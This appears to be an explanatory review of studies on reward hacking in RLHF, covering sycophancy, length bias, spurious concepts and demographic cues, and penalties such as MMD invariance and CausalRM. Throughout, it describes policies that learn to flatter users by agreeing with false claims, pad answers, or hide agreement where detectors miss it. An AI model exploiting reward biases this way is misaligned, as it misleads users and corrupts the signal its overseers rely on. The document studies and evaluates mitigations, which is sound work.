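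The difference in reward can also favour answers that disagree with the user. Suppose agreement earns a bonus of 0.5, but agreeing with a false claim incurs a penalty of 1.0 because the reward model detects the mistake. Agreeing answers then score 0.5 lower overall, and with β at 0.5 their share falls from 30% to 14%. Optimisation makes the policy less sycophantic even though the reward model is biased towards agreement. If the misconception is hard and the reward model fails to detect the mistake, the penalty disappears and the share instead rises from 30% to 54%.

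This could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the covariance could have had different signs in their best-of-N and reinforcement learning experiments, but they did not measure it.

The average score predicts which answers become more common only at first, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1. Corrections usually score 0, but one in a hundred is excellent and scores 5. Agreement has the higher average score, so its share rises from 30% to 39% when β is 2. When β is 0.5, which means stronger optimisation, the rare excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 1.4%. A few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can come to dominate in the same way.

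### From the labellers' preference to the sign of the change

Shapira and colleagues also traced the difference in average scores back to the labels. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can create it. If human preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the difference equals the average log-odds that a labeller picks the agreeing answer. With an imperfect fit, agreeing answers still score higher on average if labellers prefer them strongly enough compared with the size of the reward model's errors.

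Counting which answers labellers chose can give the wrong sign for the effect of weak optimisation, which depends on the average log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

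The researchers suspect that the preference for agreement is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, because those who hold a misconception may reward answers that repeat it. This is reasonable, but they did not test it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no preference for inappropriate agreement in Community Alignment, where users judged replies to their own prompts.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false claim, using questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

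They then applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The theory makes this direction likely, so it is more informative that scores on one model's answers predicted the change in another's. The result also makes mixed effects unsurprising, since optimisation reduced sycophancy on most prompts.

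The 30% to 40% figure is less reliable. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer and did not control for length or emotional tone, so the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style as well as agreement. These models were also fairly old and had at most 7 billion parameters.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic:

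λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If agreement earns a fixed bonus of 0.5 and the scores are otherwise alike, λ is 0.5 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. If optimisation would reduce agreement even without the penalty, λ is zero. Of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have reached.

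The penalty keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level. A policy that agreed with 30% of false claims before training would still agree with 30% afterwards, and a developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty. Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts with false claims. This prevents an increase on average, but not necessarily on every prompt.

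They did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the formula also assumes that the developer knows which prompts contain a false claim. Policies can endorse a claim indirectly, for instance by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. If the detector misses this, training with the penalty could replace open agreement with agreement that is harder to notice.

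## One study of all four exploits

Shapira and colleagues designed their penalty for policy training. A developer can also add a penalty earlier, while training the reward model, as ODIN does for length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Meta and the University of Chicago, tried one such penalty on length, sycophancy, spurious concepts and demographic cues. They trained separate reward models for the four features, so the study leaves open whether a single reward model could be free of all four problems.

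### Counterfactual invariance

The penalty aims at a property called counterfactual invariance, which comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let T be a prompt with its answer, and let Z be a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length. T(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if:

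r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

In the egg example, answer C gives the same advice as answer A in three times as many words. An invariant reward model, like the instruction-counter, scores A and C equally. It can still score B higher because B contains a second instruction.

Training directly for this property would require many pairs like A and C. Other researchers have had language models write such pairs, but Wang and colleagues consider this too hard for RLHF data, since an answer of length 100 has no obvious counterpart of length 50. They instead require the score to be statistically independent of the feature, a weaker condition that can be tested on ordinary data. For length, this means that the scores of long answers have the same distribution as the scores of short ones.

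In the causal diagram that Wang and colleagues draw, some part of the text is unaffected by Z and independent of it. An invariant reward model can use only that part, so its scores are also independent of Z.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a reward model scores long answers 1 and short answers 0 on half of the prompts, and does the opposite on the other half. Long and short answers then have the same distribution of scores, yet changing the length of any answer would change its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove more generally, in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, that independence puts no limit on how often a change in the feature would change the output. Something similar happened with triple spaces, which raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores on some topics and lowered them on others.

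Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. Length plausibly affects nearly everything in an answer, from its vocabulary to its level of detail. If it affected everything, an invariant reward model would typically have to give every answer the same score.

In practice, independence can still help. Veitch and colleagues planted a meaningless marker in clothing reviews by altering common words such as "the", and trained a classifier with a penalty for depending on it. When they switched the marker in each review, only 1.4% of the classifier's predictions changed. Comparing predictions on counterfactual pairs like these can show whether independence has also produced invariance. Wang and colleagues did not run such a test on their reward models.

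### The penalty

To measure dependence, Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)²

The maximum runs over a restricted class of functions f. If the class contained only f(s) = s, the MMD would simply compare average scores. A richer class also picks up differences in spread and shape. Developers choose the class through a kernel k, which measures how close two scores are, and the MMD then has a form that is easy to calculate:

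MMD(P, Q) = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 · average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are drawn independently from P, and t and t′ from Q. Suppose every short answer scores 1, while half of the long answers score 0 and half score 2. Both groups average 1 and the correlation between score and length is zero, so ODIN's length loss would not penalize the difference. With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, and the MMD is about 0.35. It would be zero if the two distributions matched.

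For a feature that is either present or absent, the penalty compares two groups of answers. Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort the answers into M bins and compare every bin with every other. The full loss is:

loss = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The formula in the paper applies the penalty to the scores, though parts of the text describe applying it to the reward model's internal representation.)

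The penalty has two versions. The unconditional version compares all the answers in one bin with all the answers in another. The conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected ones only with rejected ones, so long answers can still score higher on average if labellers preferred them more often.

According to Veitch and colleagues, the right version depends on how the data came about. The unconditional version is appropriate when the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and some outside factor links the label with the unwanted feature. The conditional version is appropriate when the label causes the text, as when a critic writes a review to explain a star rating. The wrong version can discard useful information, and in one of their tests it made the classifier more sensitive to the feature than no penalty at all.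 Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional version from their causal diagram. They add the conditional version for practical reasons, because developers mostly care whether the policy produces the preferred answers.

### A planted phrase, with a user who is right

All four experiments used Llama-3 8B. For sycophancy, Wang and colleagues adapted questions from Sharma and colleagues. In each prompt the user asks a question, suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained reward models on these pairs, ran PPO, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt.

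With the ordinary reward model, 92.67% of test prompts counted as sycophantic. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

The difference between the two penalties makes sense. Suppose a perfect reward model gives every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, and the preferred answers are the right ones. Because 80% of answers with the phrase are right, compared with 20% of those without it, the two groups have different score distributions, so the unconditional version penalises even this perfect model. The conditional version compares right answers only with other right answers, so it gives the perfect model no penalty.

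The experiment does not measure false agreement, because the template always inserts the correct answer as the user's suggestion, so "Yes, you are right." is true every time. A policy that confirmed only correct claims would look just as sycophantic on this test as one that confirmed everything. The original tests by Sharma and colleagues could detect sycophancy because they included wrong suggestions. The results here show that the penalty can weaken an association between a stock phrase and reward when the developer already knows the phrase. The lowest figure may not be the best one, because it is reasonable to confirm a hesitant user's correct answer.

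The paper also describes the measure in two ways. One sentence has the researchers checking whether the phrase appears in any of the 50 answers to a prompt, while the next says that the table counts prompts for which all 50 contain it. The two readings give very different pictures. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the rates per answer would be:

| Reward model | Reported share of prompts | Rate per answer if "any" | Rate per answer if "all 50" |
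|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 5.1% | 99.8% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% | 1.9% | 99.1% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% | 0.4% | 96.8% |

The "all 50" reading is more plausible because the policy had already learned from preferred answers that mostly began with the phrase. Under that reading, a policy could use the phrase in 97% of its answers and still score only 19.78%. Prompts differ, so the true rate could be much lower, though not below 19.78%.

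The results also don't include a figure for the policy before PPO. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers would make the policy use the phrase by default. Most of the 92.67% may therefore come from fine-tuning, and PPO with the ordinary reward model may have added little.

### Length against a length penalty

The length experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF because the researchers planted no bias in the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the preferred answers in the Alpaca data, trained reward models on the preference pairs, and ran PPO. Their baseline was an ordinary reward model with a fixed penalty per unit of length.

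Both methods have settings that trade length against quality, so a single run of each isn't enough to compare them. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with the MMD penalty, varying the number of bins (10, 20 or 30), the strength of the penalty and the KL coefficient. They trained another 56 with the comparison method, varying the length penalty, the KL coefficient and the learning rate. They then plotted how each policy did against the fine-tuned starting model. The policies trained with the MMD penalty did better overall, and the best of them did better than the best of the others at a given length.

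This is the most convincing of the four experiments. The feature occurs naturally, the comparison had a similar number of attempts, and the outcome concerns the policy's answers. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the paper presents it only in plots and uses an unusual score:

score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70 on this scale and 60 on the usual one. This scale doubles every policy's distance from 50 but doesn't change the order of the policies.

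The comparison is also weak, since a fixed penalty performed poorly in other studies too. The experiment also did not check for overcorrection. Wang and colleagues had their reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt and found that a stronger MMD penalty moved shorter answers up the ranking, which they interpret as a reduction in length bias. Past some point, though, a stronger penalty would create a bias against long answers, like the one in the maths test by Fein and colleagues.

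### Concepts in a sentiment task

To study spurious concepts, Wang and colleagues used the Yelp, IMDB and Amazon shoe reviews that Zhou and colleagues had labelled. They filtered each dataset to make it one-sided. On Yelp, for instance, every remaining positive review mentioned food. Each prompt was an instruction to classify a review as positive or negative. The correct label was the preferred answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

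The table gives averages over the three concepts in each dataset, calculated from the published results. The first three rows show the absolute value of Bias@C, Zhou and colleagues' measure of the shortcut. The last three show accuracy on reviews that mention the concept.

| | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias@C, Yelp | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
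| Bias@C, IMDB | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Bias@C, Amazon | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, Yelp | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy, IMDB | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy, Amazon | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |

Both penalties reduced the bias for all nine concepts, and the conditional one reduced it more for eight of them. The unconditional penalty might struggle because each review comes with both possible answers. A reward model that gives +1 to one label and −1 to the other therefore produces the same mix of scores for reviews that mention food and reviews that don't, even if it always gives the +1 to "positive" when a review mentions food. The mistake appears only when preferred and rejected answers are separated, because the preferred answer to a critical food review scores −1.

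On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6% on reviews that mentioned the concept and from 74.4% to 60.6% on the others. If the two labels are about equally common, these accuracies are not far above chance, and random guessing gives a Bias@C of about zero. Some of the improvement in Bias@C on IMDB may therefore have come from the policy getting worse at the task in general. Wang and colleagues note the trade-off and leave it to future work.

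The Yelp results are odd in the opposite way. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary reward model classified only about 70% of these reviews correctly, and adding either penalty raised this to about 98%. Sentiment classification is easy for a model of that size, so something other than the shortcut may have gone wrong in the ordinary run. The paper doesn't report accuracy before PPO, which would help settle this.

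It is also uncertain how much of the bias came from the filtering. A link between food and positive reviews should produce a positive Bias@C for food. Bias@C was 7.31 for food, but it was 18.88 for price and −15.54 for service. In four of the nine cases, the ordinary policy was biased towards calling reviews negative when they mentioned the concept.

The experiment shows that a reward model can retain a shortcut from text classification and pass it on to a policy that classifies text, and that the penalty can reduce it. Even a clean result would not have shown a concept exploit of the goblin type, because the concept is in the user's review, which the policy can't change. The policy only chooses between two labels, so it can't earn reward by bringing up food.

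### Discrimination before and after training

Wang and colleagues measured demographic bias with Discrim-eval, a dataset that Fein and colleagues also used. It comes from an Anthropic study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions about a hypothetical person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or offer a job. "Yes" is always the good outcome for that person.

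The explicit version states an age, a gender and a race, as in "a 30-year-old white female accountant". It has 9,450 questions, covering nine ages, three genders and five races. The implicit version states the age but conveys race and gender only through a name.

For each question, the researchers convert the model's probability of answering "yes" to log-odds. They then fit a regression that estimates the effect of each demographic attribute while allowing for differences between the 70 decisions. The resulting discrimination score is relative to a 60-year-old white man. A positive score means better treatment and a negative score means worse. If the baseline probability is 50%, a score of +1.0 corresponds to a probability of 73%. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and most non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60.

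Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that contained demographic keywords. They sorted the examples into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three genders and five races. The keyword list is crude, with "sophisticated" as a sign of middle age and "gay" and "lesbian" under non-binary gender. Many texts presumably mention only one attribute, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they assigned these texts to bins that combine age, gender and race.

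| Discrimination score | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, average | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Implicit, gender | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Implicit, race | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| Implicit, age | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Implicit, average | 0.334 | 0.224 | 0.158 | 0.107 |

The discrimination experiment is the only one of the four that reports a score for the policy before PPO. Implicit discrimination fell from 0.334 before PPO to 0.224 after training with the ordinary, uncorrected reward model. Explicit discrimination rose from 0.007 to 0.018, but a score of 0.018 moves a probability of 50% by less than half a percentage point. The experiment therefore does not show that the reward model created the bias or that the policy exploited it.

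The penalties reduced the implicit average further. At a baseline probability of 50%, the change from 0.224 to 0.107 reduces the gap between groups from about 5.6 percentage points to 2.7. Nearly two-thirds of that improvement comes from age, which the implicit questions state as a number. Race, which the questions only hint at through a name, barely improved under the unconditional penalty. The gender score worsened from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty.

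All the published scores are positive, so Wang and colleagues seem to have dropped the signs, and readers can't tell which groups the policies favoured. The paper also gives no margins of error for these scores. To check general quality, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers to 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. They report that the penalty made little difference.

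The two versions of the penalty correspond to two well-known fairness standards that are usually incompatible. As Veitch and colleagues point out, unconditional independence is demographic parity, which requires every group to have the same distribution of outcomes. Conditional independence is equalised odds, which requires this only among people with the same true label. A developer who picks one version for its better score on Discrim-eval is also choosing a fairness standard.

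### A rival method that needs no list of features

The MMD penalty works only on features that the developer has named and can detect in every training example. Length and a planted phrase are easy to name and detect, but the penalty would not have helped OpenAI with goblins until someone had noticed them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method, CausalRM, that needs no such list. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. Training then combines several objectives:

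- The score depends only on the causal part, which learns from the usual preference loss.
- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so neither can simply become empty.
- An adversary, a small extra network, tries to predict the label from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make it fail.

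The adversary is meant to keep anything relevant to the reward out of the non-causal part, but it learns what is relevant only from the labels. If length predicts the label, the adversary can use length, and training then pushes length out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs length, so it may end up in the causal part, where it can affect the score. The egg example has the same problem, and only the limit on information directly counters it.

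In the experiments, the adversary nonetheless seemed to help. Yang and colleagues grouped correct maths solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average normalised scores. It was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.13 without the adversary. The MMD penalty and ODIN, which both explicitly target length, had standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12.

The ordinary reward model and the other general-purpose methods in this test gave longer solutions clearly lower scores, as Fein and colleagues found with recent reward models, so CausalRM was reducing a bias against length. However, the solutions answer different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so scores that stay the same regardless of length are not necessarily ideal. In a further test, the researchers changed the final answer, and CausalRM's score moved more than those of the other reward models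 they tested. This is some evidence that it had not just become indifferent to what the solutions said.

To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They added it at random to 30% of the test answers and measured accuracy on the original labels. This is a good test of whether a reward model relies on a stock phrase, but it is even further from sycophancy than the test by Wang and colleagues, because the phrase does not agree with anything the user has claimed.

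The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the labels in the two tests. "Other benchmarks" are datasets from different sources than the training data.

| Reward model | Maths | Maths, other benchmarks | Planted phrase | Planted phrase, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
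| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

These results support Wang and colleagues more than they first appear to. Training on the planted phrase lowered the ordinary reward model's score on HH-RLHF by 11.4 points. The MMD penalty recovered 7.9 of those points, in a test run by a different team that had good reason to want its own method to win. CausalRM did better than the MMD penalty without any information about the phrase, leading by 3.5 points in that test and by 0.8 on the maths problems most like its training data.

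Yang and colleagues also trained policies with CausalRM. On maths problems like those in the training data, the CausalRM policy got 74.0% of final answers right, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. They report no policies trained with the MMD penalty or ODIN. They tested for length and the planted phrase only in the reward models, so it is still unknown whether CausalRM makes a policy less wordy or less sycophantic.

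In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) work out when a method can identify spurious features from the data without being told which they are. They name the same four biases as Wang and colleagues and observe that such corrections often work but may lack theoretical guarantees. To handle unnamed features, they compare labellers. They assume that each labeller's judgments depend on real quality plus some personal quirks. Under further technical assumptions, whatever all the labellers share can be recovered from their ratings, and it equals quality as long as no quirk is common to everyone.

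Ng and colleagues proved this result, but their experiments covered only named features. The condition about quirks is also the most likely to fail for length and flattery. If every labeller slightly favours long or agreeable answers, they share that preference, and the method would treat it as quality.
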